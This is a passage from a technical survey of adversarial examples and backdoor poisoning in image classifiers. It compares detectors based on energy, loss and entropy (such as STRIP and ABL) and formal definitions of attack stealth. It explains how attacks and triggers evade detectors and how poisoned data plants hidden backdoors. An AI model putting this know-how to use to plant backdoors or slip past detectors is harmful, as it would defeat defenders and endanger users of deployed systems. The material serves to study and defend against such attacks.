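The 2026 results of Gursoy and Mansard are far less encouraging. They attacked the same four ImageNet classifiers on which they had compared detectors of ordinary outliers, using ten attacks that took no account of any detector. Most of the attacks had a budget of 4/255, half that of Beadini and Masi. The energy detector flagged high energies, as it does for outliers. The table gives its AUROC for nine of the attacks and the average over all ten:

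| Attack | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 73.5% | 73.3% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| PGD | 49.4% | 68.3% | 56.0% | 58.6% |
| BIM | 44.3% | 72.3% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| PGD-BPDA | 43.7% | 70.7% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| APGD | 49.9% | 71.9% | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Masked PGD | 52.6% | 71.5% | 69.8% | 63.5% |
| C&W | 59.6% | 66.3% | 51.7% | 55.3% |
| DeepFool | 61.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 55.2% |
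| Square | 62.3% | 70.8% | 64.6% | 60.3% |
| Average of ten | 54.6% | 70.3% | 59.6% | 59.4% |

BIM is FGSM repeated in small steps. PGD-BPDA here is PGD run for 100 steps; BPDA itself estimates slopes through parts of a defence that have none. Masked PGD alters only a patch of the image, but by much more than 4/255. DeepFool estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and moves the image just across it. The tenth attack, AutoAttack, combines several others and gave nearly the same results as APGD.

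On ResNet-50, a detector that flags high energies has an AUROC of 43.7% against PGD-BPDA, which is worse than chance. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it has to flag 96% of the clean ones, while random flagging would flag only 95%. Flagging low energies instead raises the AUROC to 56.3% for PGD-BPDA but lowers it from 73.5% to 26.5% for FGSM. If the detector must use one direction chosen before the attack is known, neither choice works well against both attacks on this classifier. Defining stealth therefore includes deciding whether the detector can flag both high and low energies.

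For the other three classifiers, however, all the values are above 50%, including those for PGD, BIM and APGD, so the attacks raised the energy more often than they lowered it. If the attacks also raised the loss, as they are designed to, the class energy of the correct class must have risen even more. The attacks therefore seem to have worked mainly by lowering the correct logit. Mirza and colleagues' finding that PGD lowers the energy evidently does not hold for every classifier.

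C&W and DeepFool gave values between 52% and 66%. The dog example predicts slightly high energy for an attack that stops at the boundary, but softmax confidence should detect such an attack much better. When two classes are tied, neither can have a probability above 50%, which is low for a clean image. Yet the AUROC of softmax confidence against C&W was only between 52% and 60%.

Part of the reason may be that some of the "attacked" images had hardly changed. An attack that stops as soon as the classifier is wrong makes little or no change to an image that was already misclassified. In a sample of 2,000 ImageNet images that Gursoy and Mansard used for another test, the four classifiers got between 15% and 24% wrong before any attack. The results for the individual attacks don't separate such images from successful attacks, and including them would pull every detector's AUROC towards 50%.

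Energy was not unusually bad among the 15 existing detectors in the comparison. It came second on RegNet and twelfth on ResNet-50, and its average over the four classifiers was 61.0%, against 59.9% for softmax confidence. The best results came from TriScore, Gursoy and Mansard's own detector, which combines three scores:

- the energy after subtracting each class's average logit;
- a boundary score, which compares the lead of the top class with how quickly that lead changes as the network's internal features change;
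- a consistency score, which measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped.

The detector gives more weight to whichever score is unusually high for a given image. Its average AUROC was 62.1% on ResNet-50, 72.0% on RegNet, 63.1% on ViT-B/16 and 65.9% on Swin-T, the highest of all the detectors on each classifier. On RegNet, it beat plain energy by less than two points. Gursoy and Mansard don't claim that it withstands an attacker who knows about it, and it didn't in their tests.

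AUROC makes these detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. With thresholds that flag 5% of clean images, the adjusted energy score caught 7.4% of attacked images on ResNet-50, 16.9% on RegNet, 6.8% on ViT-B/16 and 7.8% on Swin-T. Flagging at random would catch 5%. TriScore, which includes the energy score, caught 13.2%, 10.5%, 6.4% and 6.8%, so it did worse than the energy score alone on every classifier except ResNet-50.

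### Why the two studies disagree

Beadini and Masi caught 98% of PGD examples, while Gursoy and Mansard got AUROCs between 49% and 68% for the same attack. Different thresholds can't explain this gap, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The choice to flag high rather than low energies can't explain it either, because flagging low energies would give AUROCs of 51% on ResNet-50 and between 32% and 44% on the other three classifiers.

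The most obvious difference is the budget. An attack with half the budget might end before the energy has fallen very far. A budget of 4/255 is still enough to change the label, since other 40-step attacks in the same paper fooled the classifiers on at least 99.7% of correctly classified images. More steps didn't consistently lower the energy. The AUROC was lower for the 100-step PGD-BPDA than for PGD on ResNet-50, but higher on the other three classifiers.

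The classifiers probably matter more. When Mirza and colleagues attacked undefended residual networks of several depths on CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the energy much less in the deeper ones. Beadini and Masi used a ResNet10, whereas the shallowest residual network in the 2026 comparison has 50 layers. The comparison also includes two transformers, which Beadini and Masi did not test.

The number of classes may also contribute. Detection depends on how large the shift is relative to the spread of clean energies. With 1,000 classes, differences between the classes' usual logits can widen that spread and hide a shift that would be obvious with ten. The detector worked on imagenette, so large images alone are not the problem.

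Mirza and colleagues found that PGD lowered the energy of an undefended ImageNet classifier at a budget of 8/255, so ImageNet alone does not explain the reversal. The budget, architecture and training remain possible explanations, but neither group varied these one at a time. Running PGD at both budgets on the same four classifiers would show how much the budget matters and would take little compute.

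The direction of the energy shift depends on both the classifier and the attack, so a threshold copied from a paper on another classifier may be on the wrong side. A defender could check for this before deployment by measuring the energies of a few hundred PGD, FGSM and C&W examples on their own classifier, although the results would be little guide to attacks outside the sample.

### Training a detector to separate the energies

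If attacks do not reliably move the energy in one direction, a defender can train a network so that they do. The simplest way is to use Liu and colleagues' energy penalty, with attacked images in place of the outliers. After training, PGD and FGSM examples should both have high energy, even if PGD lowered it before, so one threshold can detect both.

The defender can apply the penalty in several places. Fine-tuning the classifier is the most direct option, but it changes the gradients that attacks follow, so the defender has to generate new attacks throughout training. Adding a projection head, a small network that takes the classifier's internal features as input, avoids this because the classifier stays frozen and its predictions don't change. Layer-wise energy separation widens the energy gap one layer at a time, so that a difference too small to see in the first layers can grow in later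 ones.

A trained energy is a different kind of evidence from the plain energy score. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but leaves the predictions unchanged. A defender could therefore train a separate network to choose that number for each image, make it strongly negative for attacked images, and produce any energies without changing the classifier's predictions. The result would be an ordinary learned detector whose output is called "energy", and the density argument would not support it.

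It also has the usual weaknesses of learned detectors. Miller and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar attacks applies fully, because the training examples now determine the score as well as the threshold. Good results are almost certain on the attacks used in training, so a more useful test holds out whole families of attack. For example, the network could be trained on PGD and tested on C&W, which hardly changes the plain energy and so gives the network less to amplify.

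Carlini and Wagner's result with the extra "adversarial" class is another reason for caution. That detector also learned from attacked images, and it failed completely against an attacker who knew about it. But the defender can keep a trained energy's parameters secret, so the attacker may first have to train an imitation of the detector.

### What adversarial training does to the energy

Adversarial training makes the classifier harder to fool. In Mądry and colleagues' standard version, the developer attacks each batch of training images with PGD and trains the classifier to give the attacked images their correct labels. The classifier has to respond similarly to an image and its attacked version, and their energies tend to become similar too.

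Mirza and colleagues measured this with the energy gap, the energy of a clean image minus that of its attacked version:

ΔE(x) = E(x) − E(x*)

Here x* is the attacked image. For PGD on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the gap is large and positive because the attack lowers the energy. The paper also compares the gap for eight published robust classifiers whose accuracy under attack ranges from 49.25% to 70.69%. The gaps of the test images cluster more closely around zero as the classifiers become more robust.

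Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust, but it also closes the large energy gap that Beadini and Masi's detector relies on. That loss is tolerable if the classifier now labels attacked images correctly, but even the most robust of the eight classifiers still misclassified about 29% of images under attack. The detector matters most for those images. However, the gaps were measured over all test images, including those on which the attack failed, so it is an open question whether successful attacks on a robust classifier still have unusual energies.

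The gap also changes during training in a way that reveals robust overfitting, where the classifier keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. In standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean and attacked training images had similar energies at first. When the error on attacked test images began to rise, the gap fell steeply below zero, so the attacked training images had higher energy than the clean ones. The dog example suggests why. An attack raises the energy as long as the correct class still scores highest, and a classifier that has memorised its training images keeps the right label even under attack.

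Training with FGSM instead of PGD takes less compute but can fail more abruptly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy against FGSM rises sharply. Mirza and colleagues found that the energy gap then moves in the opposite direction from robust overfitting, with clean images ending up at much higher energy than attacked ones. Developers usually check for this failure by running PGD throughout training, which takes a lot of compute. The energy gap could detect it with less, since training already computes the logits of the attacked images and a pass over the clean ones adds little.

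A popular alternative called TRADES keeps the gap near zero for most of training and overfits less. It trains on clean images with the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for any difference between the clean and attacked predictions. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and Mirza and colleagues rewrite it in terms of energies:

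penalty = average over classes of [ E(x*,k) − E(x,k) ] + E(x) − E(x*)

The average weights each class *k* by its probability for the clean image. The last two terms are the energy gap, and Mirza and colleagues conclude that TRADES implicitly aligns the two energies. The equation alone doesn't establish that, because adding 10 to every logit of the attacked image raises the gap by 10 and lowers the average by 10, which leaves the penalty unchanged. TRADES can therefore make the predictions match without aligning the energies. The measured gaps show that the energies do match in practice, so how networks learn must be part of the explanation.

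In 2024, Mirza and colleagues also proposed a training method that gives more weight to images whose energy is close to zero, because images with very low energy seemed to cause the overfitting. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.63%, compared with 24.29% for TRADES. The follow-up paper partly revises this explanation, attributing some of the benefit of such weighting to the smaller overall loss that the weights produce rather than to which images receive more weight.

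The 2025 paper replaces the weights with a penalty on changes in energy between clean and attacked images, and reports that this reduces both kinds of overfitting. The penalty also trains the classifier to remove the energy difference that an energy detector would use to catch PGD attacks.

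## How poisoned data and triggers change loss, entropy and energy

A classifier learns a backdoor the same way it learns to recognise dogs, but the backdoor is usually easier to learn. Dogs differ in shape, colour and pose, while a typical trigger looks much the same in every poisoned sample and always comes with the same label. If 5% of the training images carry the trigger, a batch of 128 contains about six of them, and all six push the same weights in the same direction. In *PureEBM*, Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, and a network designed to train in ten epochs had learned the backdoor by the end of the first.

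A defender can therefore look for two signs of poisoning without knowing what the trigger looks like. During training, the loss should fall sooner on poisoned samples than on clean ones. After training, the classifier should keep predicting the attacker's class while the trigger is visible, even if the rest of the input changes.

### Isolating the samples with the lowest loss

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which Yige Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the first sign. It trains a classifier on the suspect data for a few epochs and sets aside the samples with the lowest loss. After further training, it "unlearns" those samples by raising the loss on them.

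To widen the gap between clean and poisoned samples, ABL changes the loss in the first stage:

modified loss = sign(loss − γ) · loss

While a sample's loss is above the threshold γ, training proceeds as usual. Once the loss falls below γ, the sign of the training objective flips for that sample, and the next step pushes its loss back up. Samples that the classifier learns slowly therefore stay near γ, while those it learns quickly end up far below it.

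The upward push may fail to bring the fast samples back because the slope of the cross-entropy gets closer to zero as the loss falls. The slope with respect to the labelled class's logit is that class's predicted probability minus 1. At a loss of 0.5, the probability is 61% and the slope is −0.39. At a loss of 0.01, the probability is 99% and the slope is −0.01, so the push is about forty times weaker.

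*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) tested ABL on CIFAR-10 against seven backdoor attacks. On average it isolated 90.64% of the poisoned samples and 1.07% of the clean ones. For BadNets, with 2,500 of the 50,000 images poisoned, the rates were 94.76% and 0.68%, so ABL missed 131 poisoned images and isolated about 320 clean ones.

The unlearning stage can still work when some poisoned samples are missed. Across nine attacks, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 98.91% to 2.70%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.04% to 89.41%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to excessive unlearning. They were testing ABL as a competitor to their own method, so its developers might have got better results with it.

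Loss doesn't reliably separate poisoned samples from clean ones, even when the backdoor works. Some poisoned samples keep a high loss, and clean images from an easy class can look suspicious because their loss is low. Chen and colleagues therefore use loss only to pick a starting set. They treat the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean, then compare the two groups' internal features to sort the remaining data. The method found 99.95% of poisoned samples and wrongly isolated 0.06% of clean ones. When the researchers filled 80% of the "poisoned" starting set with clean images, it still found over 99.7% of the poisoned samples in each of five attacks.

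### When the poisoned samples are hard to learn

Poisoned samples can also have an unusually high loss. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Like Oil and Water* while studying Just Train Twice, which helps classifiers perform better on under-represented groups. The method first trains a heavily regularised model, with a strong penalty on large weights. It treats the samples this model misclassifies as members of small groups and repeats them many times when training the final classifier.

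The Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training photographs of land birds and water birds. In one experiment, 1% of them, about 48 images, were poisoned with a white square and a wrong label. The first model misclassified 98.5% of the poisoned images but only 5.0% of those from the largest groups. On a much larger collection of celebrity faces, also with 1% poisoned, it misclassified 99.9% of the poisoned images and 9.8% of those from the largest groups. Both tasks have two classes, so a misclassified sample has a loss of at least 0.69. At that stage, almost all the samples ABL isolated would have been the wrong ones.

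This happened because the model had not yet learned the trigger, not because of anything the attacker did, so the model also had no working backdoor. When the researchers stopped the method from repeating any poisoned samples, the final attack success rate was 0.5% on the birds and 0.3% on the faces. When the method repeated them as designed, the rates were 20.4% and 97.7%. The absence of low-loss samples is therefore poor evidence that a dataset is safe, because a later stage of training can strengthen a backdoor that the first stage barely learned.

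Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, loss cannot separate poisoned samples from legitimate minority groups. The attacker takes images from the group that the model classifies most confidently and changes their labels. In a two-class task, if the model gives that group's correct class an average probability of 95%, it gives the false label 5% on average, less than it gives the correct label in any legitimate group. If probabilities vary little within each group, the poisoned samples almost always have higher loss than the legitimate ones. However, the proof covers relabelled images without a trigger, so it describes a model before it has learned a backdoor and provides little information about loss afterwards.

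Heavy regularisation should also weaken detectors that rely on a trained model's confidence. Small weights tend to produce small logits, which softmax turns into more even probabilities. If the model's predictions are uncertain for triggered inputs too, a detector can't identify those inputs by their unusually high confidence.

### STRIP: blending the input with clean images

A well-trained classifier is often nearly certain about clean photographs too, so one confident prediction is little evidence of a backdoor. STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests whether the certainty survives a drastic change to the input. It proceeds as follows:

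1. Blend the input with many clean images, one at a time, so that each copy shows both pictures.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and compute the entropy of its class probabilities.
3. Average the entropies and flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

H = −Σ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1.58 bits when three classes share it equally. The defender can set the threshold using only clean images.

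Suppose that a backdoored classifier calls any image with a certain sticker a cat. It gives a clean dog photograph probabilities of 0.98 for dog, 0.01 for cat and 0.01 for horse. With the sticker, the first two swap places. Both predictions have an entropy of 0.16 bits, so entropy can't separate the two photographs. After blending with three clean images, the made-up probabilities for dog, cat and horse might be:

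| Blended with | Without sticker | Entropy | With sticker | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1.37 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| A horse | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.02, 0.95, 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Another dog | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.04, 0.94, 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Average | | 1.10 | | 0.29 |

A threshold of 0.5 bits would flag only the photograph with the sticker. STRIP needs many blends because an unlucky choice of images could make a clean input seem suspicious. In the third row, for example, a clean photograph of a dog blended with one of another dog still looks like a dog.

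Gao and colleagues reported that STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 1%. On CIFAR-10 and a collection of traffic signs, both error rates were zero. STRIP did much worse in later tests with more varied triggers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) measured an average AUROC of 70.30% for STRIP over twelve triggers. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 39.60% of the triggered inputs.

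The average combines very different results for different triggers. STRIP's AUROC was 97.32% for a simple trigger on handwritten digits and 94.80% for sunglasses on faces. For WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, it was 34.97% on CIFAR-10 and 36.31% on traffic signs. An AUROC far below 50% means that the triggered inputs usually had higher entropy than the clean ones. STRIP's blending leaves a sticker recognisable but probably hides a slight warp, and an attacker can design a trigger to exploit this.

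Blending should be a poor test for ordinary adversarial examples for a similar reason. PGD fits a small change to one image. Blending that image equally with an unrelated one halves the change and adds new content, so there is no particular reason to expect the wrong prediction to persist.

### Amplifying the pixel values

Scaled prediction consistency also checks whether an image keeps its predicted class when altered, but it doesn't need clean images to blend in. The detector multiplies every pixel value by 2, then 3 and so on, and caps the results at the maximum pixel value. It then counts how many of these copies keep the original predicted class. Guo and colleagues built the 2023 detector SCALE-UP on the observation that triggered images keep their class more often than clean ones.

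Whether making a photograph several times brighter changes its predicted class depends on details of the network. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If such a network only multiplied by weights and applied ReLU, doubling the pixels would double every logit and leave the top class unchanged. Predictions change because real layers also add constants, and because bright areas reach the maximum pixel value and lose their detail. A trigger that is already black and white would lose less detail than a dog's fur.

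When Chen and colleagues tested SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, it flagged 40.63% of poisoned samples and 40.81% of clean ones. The two rates differed by no more than about 1.3 percentage points for any attack, including BadNets, which uses a fixed patch. The score was therefore almost useless for telling poisoned samples from clean ones, even though they chose the threshold most favourable to it. It is hard to tell how much of this failure is due to the method and how much to the way a rival team ran it.

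Another detector from 2023 relies on the opposite pattern. Under corruptions such as noise or blur, a backdoored classifier's predictions stay fairly consistent for clean images but vary with the type of corruption for triggered ones. Both patterns can occur because some changes leave the trigger intact and others destroy it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which kind of change to use, or whether a stable or an unstable prediction is suspicious.

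### What a trigger does to the logit energy

Backdoor training determines the classifier's confidence on a triggered input, but not the input's energy. Suppose the dog photograph with the sticker gets logits of 1 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for horse. The classifier is 99.95% sure it is a cat, and the energy is −9.00, far below the clean photograph's −4.17. Logits of −4, 4 and −5 give the same confidence but an energy of −4.00, slightly above the clean value. The trigger works by raising the cat logit in the first case, and mostly by lowering the others in the second. The cross-entropy is the same in both cases, so a detector that flags low energy might catch one backdoor and miss another that works just as well.

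Experiments would have to show which case is typical, and direct tests of the logit energy score on triggered inputs are scarce. Fu and colleagues come close. They tested the energy score on ordinary outliers, with an average AUROC of 92.32% when CIFAR-10 was the normal data, but left it out of their comparison on backdoors. That comparison used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, and counted the triggered ones as outliers:

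| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap index | Similarity to the internal features of clean images | 96.68% | 12 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from each class's typical features | 75.94% | 10 |
| STRIP | Entropy after blending | 70.30% | 12 |
| GEM | An energy computed from feature distances | 58.08% | 10 |
| Softmax confidence | Probability of the top class | 54.92% | 10 |

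Fu and colleagues' own method, the overlap index, needs only ten clean images per class. It compares an input's feature vector with those of the clean images by its distance from their average and by its length.

Softmax confidence did little better than guessing, as expected from the dog example. The detector treats low confidence as suspicious, but a trigger usually produces high confidence. On one CIFAR-10 trigger, its AUROC was 29.90%, so reversing the score would have given about 70%. On an invisible trigger in ImageNet photographs, however, the AUROC was 93.61% without reversal.

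Of the methods in the table, GEM is the closest to the energy score. It is the Gaussian version that Morteza and Li tested on ordinary outliers. The results Fu and colleagues report for it are inconsistent. Its AUROC is low, but its average true positive rate is 91.57% at a false positive rate of 5%, which would require an AUROC of at least 87%. On several triggers its AUROC is exactly 50%, as it would be if every input had the same score. Identical scores would also explain the high detection rate, if the evaluation flagged all the tied inputs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an energy that varies between inputs can detect triggers.

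Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, tested another outlier detector on backdoors. Their method, AROS, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's internal features and samples unlikely points from it as fake outliers. It then trains a small network to tell these from real features, and uses the probability of "outlier" as the score. The score isn't a logit energy. The results below are probably AUROCs, the paper's main measure, although the original table doesn't name one:

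| Trigger | Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | AROS | 80.3% | 67.5% | 72.8% |
| BadNets | STRIP | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| WaNet | AROS | 62.7% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| WaNet | STRIP | 39.5% | 48.5% | 35.6% |
| SSBA | AROS | 57.2% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| SSBA | STRIP | 36.4% | 68.5% | 64.1% |

SSBA hides a different, nearly invisible pattern in each image. STRIP's results for WaNet are close to those Fu and colleagues report on both shared datasets, so its failure against WaNet doesn't seem to be specific to one team's set-up.

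Mirzaei and Mathis explain that triggers are hard for outlier detectors in general because they change an image's pixels but not what it shows. Ordinary outliers show something different from normal images, while a photograph of a dog with a trigger added is still a photograph of a dog. Triggers may be especially hard for AROS because its training makes its score insensitive to small changes in an image, such as a subtle trigger.

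Testing the energy score directly would take little compute. The test would compare the energies of the same test images with and without a trigger, using a few classifiers backdoored with different triggers. The results should include the direction of each shift, since some triggers may raise the energy and others lower it, as test-time attacks do.

### Poisoned images in a separate energy model

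Pooladzandi and colleagues compute energy with a separate convolutional network instead of from a classifier's logits. The network is trained without class labels and outputs a single number, the energy, for each image. Unlike ordinary classifier training, this training also raises the energy of images generated from the model, so the energy should be a better guide to which images look natural.

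Poisoned images had clearly higher energies than clean ones in this model, which the paper shows with histograms, without giving a detection rate. A detector would therefore flag high energies here, whereas Beadini and Masi flag low energies to detect PGD. The two findings are compatible because this network models photographs and theirs is a classifier. A poisoned image can contain textures that are rare in photographs, which raises its energy under a model of photographs, but the same textures may increase a classifier's logits and so lower the energy computed from them.

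Rather than reject high-energy images, Pooladzandi and colleagues alter every training image before the classifier sees it. Each step moves the image towards lower energy and adds some noise:

x(t+1) = x(t) − Δ · ∇G(x(t)) + √(2Δ) · noise

Here G(x) is the energy of the image, ∇G is its slope with respect to each pixel, and Δ is the step size. After about 150 to 200 steps, the resulting image is closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version. Many more steps would start to erase the features the classifier needs.

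In tests on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, purification reduced the average success rate of Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, from 43.95% to 1.27% over ten triggers. For the most effective trigger, the rate fell from 93.59% to 2.16%. Average accuracy on clean images dropped from 94.89% to 92.91%. Too few purification steps can leave some triggers effective. On the fast ten-epoch network, 25 steps reduced the average success rate to 10.59%, but one trigger still worked 84.60% of the time. With 50 steps, the highest rate for any trigger was 3.74%.

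It is less clear that the energy gap explains why purification works. In one test, every image used to train the energy model carried a Narcissus trigger, so the model could have learned to treat triggers as normal. Purification still cut the average attack success rate to 1.38%, possibly because noise and smoothing destroy fine patterns whether or not the model gives them high energy. This result supports the defence, but it also means that purification results can't replace a test of energy as a detector.

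### Why correctly labelled poisons leave different marks

PGD raises the loss on the image it alters, which often gives that image unusual logits. An attacker who poisons images without changing their labels has no reason to raise the loss on those images, which only have to influence how the classifier learns.

Gradient matching, another attack that Pooladzandi and colleagues tested, shows how this works without a trigger. The attacker wants the classifier to give one particular test image a chosen wrong label, and alters some training images so that

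slope of loss(target image, wrong label) ≈ c · Σ slope of loss(poisoned image, correct label)

where *c* is a positive constant. These slopes are with respect to the classifier's weights rather than the pixels. When training reduces the loss on the poisoned images, it also reduces the loss on the target image with the wrong label. Each poisoned image can keep an ordinary loss, because only their combined slope matters. At test time, the target image is completely unaltered. Scores that look for a perturbation have none to find, and STRIP has no trigger to expose.

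A backdoor that repeats a trigger can be detected even when its poisoned samples are correctly labelled. In tests by Chen and colleagues, ABL isolated 90.60% and 92.52% of the poisoned samples in two clean-label backdoor attacks, about as many as in attacks with false labels. The low loss of clean-label samples is unsurprising, because the classifier can use both the image's normal features and the trigger to predict the label. The two kinds of attack should differ mainly at the start of training, when falsely labelled images have a high loss because their normal features conflict with their labels. That loss falls once the classifier learns the trigger.

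The opposite strategy, removing samples that stand out as hard or unusual, works better against attacks without a repeated trigger. EPIc removes training samples whose gradients are isolated from the others. In Pooladzandi and colleagues' tests, it reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 44% to 10%, but reduced that of Narcissus only from 43.95% to 27.31%. It also tends to remove unusual clean samples. On the celebrity faces, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured 40.5% accuracy on the worst-classified group with normal EPIc, and 54.8% when they stopped it from removing samples from small groups.

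Poisoned examples can also have high loss for reasons unrelated to the poisoning. In the bird experiment, the first model misclassified all the gradient-matching poisons despite their correct labels. The attacker had made them from photographs in the rarest group, water birds on land, and the model misclassified 96.2% of that group anyway.

### Segmentation models

Semantic segmentation, which self-driving cars use to interpret a scene, assigns a class to every pixel. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, built backdoors that make such models label a car as road, for example, or detect a vehicle on an empty street. Across twelve attacks, seven models and three datasets, the attacks worked well and barely affected performance on clean images. Six representative backdoor defences gave only limited protection. The attack optimises the trigger for effectiveness, so the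 attacker doesn't have to tailor it to any of the defences.

A single entropy for the whole image works poorly for this task. Suppose a triggered car covers 2% of the pixels, and that after blending their entropy is 0 bits while every other pixel's is 1 bit. The image's average entropy is then 0.98 bits, and normal variation between street scenes would easily hide the 0.02-bit drop.

Two of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues describe make detection harder. In one, the model mislabels only the car that carries the trigger and treats other cars normally. In the other, the backdoor needs both the trigger and a second condition, such as the car being red. Testing for this backdoor by blending in another photograph can change the car's apparent colour and switch the backdoor off.

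Measuring entropy separately for each region would make a small triggered object easier to detect, but it would cause more false alarms. With 50 independent regions per image and a 1% false positive rate for each, a detector would flag about 40% of clean images.

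## What it means for an attack to be stealthy

Researchers use "stealthy" for several different properties, and an attack can have one without the others. The word may mean that each attacked input gets an ordinary score, that the scores of many attacked inputs follow the same distribution as clean ones, or that the attack both fools the classifier and escapes the detector. For a backdoor, it may mean that the altered model behaves normally on clean inputs, or that no efficient test can tell it from an honestly trained one. In some papers, it means only that people can't see the change to the input.

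### One score in range, or a whole distribution

By the simplest definition, which applies to each input separately, an attack is stealthy if the input's score falls in the range that the detector accepts. Suppose clean energies follow a normal distribution with a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is set to flag the 5% of clean inputs with the highest energies. The threshold is then −8.71, so an attacked image with an energy of −8.8 passes.

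Suppose the attacker gives every image an energy of −8.8. The detector flags none of them, because it accepts that score. But the scores as a group are distributed very differently from clean scores, so another detector that flags only energies between −8.85 and −8.75 would catch all of them and flag about 0.6% of clean images.

A stricter definition requires the attacked and clean scores to have the same distribution. Some attacked inputs can still be caught under this definition, because a detector that flags 5% of clean inputs will also flag 5% of attacked ones. An attacker who needs to get only one image through cares mainly about keeping its score in the accepted range, but one who sends thousands also has to worry about the distribution, because the defender can pool evidence over many inputs.

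### A limit on every detector

Control theory has exact definitions of stealth, developed for attacks on machines such as drones. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) defines an attack as strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than random guessing. This comparison uses both the true and false positive rates, because a detector that always raises the alarm catches every attack.

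Strict stealth is often out of reach, so Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, allow a margin ε. They state it as a limit on the sum of a detector's two error rates. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2024), in *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, give an equivalent version that is easier to read. An attack is ε-stealthy if every possible detector satisfies

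TPR − FPR ≤ ε

(This ε has nothing to do with the ε that limits how far an attacker may change a pixel.)

The best achievable value of TPR − FPR is the total variation distance between the clean distribution P and the attacked distribution Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx

Here p and q are the densities of P and Q. A detector can be described by the set of inputs it flags. Its TPR is the probability of that set under Q, and its FPR is the probability under P. Adding an input to the set increases TPR − FPR only if the input is more likely under Q than under P. The best set therefore contains exactly those inputs, and its TPR − FPR equals the total variation distance, which is why that distance is the limit.

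The limit applies to every possible detector. If the distance is 0.1, a detector that flags 5% of clean inputs can catch at most 15% of attacked ones.

Total variation is hard to calculate for complicated data, so both papers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. They show that an attack is ε-stealthy if

KL(Q‖P) ≤ log( 1 / (1 − ε²) )

For ε = 0.1, a divergence of no more than about 0.01 guarantees that an attack is ε-stealthy, but an attack with a larger divergence may also be ε-stealthy. Strict stealth requires a divergence of exactly zero.

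In the paper by Bai and colleagues, ε instead limits how quickly the false alarm rate can fall as measurements accumulate, for a detector that keeps catching a fixed share of attacks. With ε = 0.01, the rate could shrink roughly in proportion to e^(−0.01k) after *k* measurements. That factor is 37% after 100 measurements and 0.005% after 1,000. Khazraei and Pajic point out that such an attack may eventually become detectable, whereas their own limit stays the same however long the attack lasts.

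### A shifted average, and how rare attacks are

The clean energies from before have a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2. If an attack raises the mean to −9 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, a detector that flags high energies has an AUROC of 86%. But with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, it catches only 44% of attacked ones.

The table shows what happens at three thresholds if one input in 10,000 is an attack:

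| Flag energies above | Attacked inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10.50 | 77% | 23% | 0.03% |
| −8.71 | 44% | 5% | 0.09% |
| −5.82 | 5.6% | 0.1% | 0.56% |

The first row has the largest possible gap between the two rates, 55 percentage points, which is the total variation distance between the two bell curves. However, its alarms are the least reliable. The strictest threshold removes most of the false alarms but misses almost 95% of the attacks.

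An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by TPR/FPR. In the second row that is 44/5, or about 9, so the odds go from about 1 in 10,000 to about 9 in 10,000. The alarm is evidence of an attack, but not enough to justify rejecting an input if false alarms cause serious problems. A defender might use it to decide which inputs get a slower second check.

ε-stealth limits the difference between the two rates and not their ratio. Suppose 1% of attacked images contain a pattern that never occurs in clean images, and the other 99% are indistinguishable from clean ones. The total variation distance is 0.01, so the attack is 0.01-stealthy. Yet a detector for that pattern never raises a false alarm, and every alarm it raises is real. A small ε may be little comfort to an attacker who can't afford to get caught even once.

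### Equal averages and two-sided tests

An attack can leave the average energy unchanged and still be detectable. Suppose the energies of attacked inputs also have a mean of −12, but a standard deviation of 4. A random attacked input is equally likely to have a higher or lower energy than a random clean one, so the AUROC is exactly 50%.

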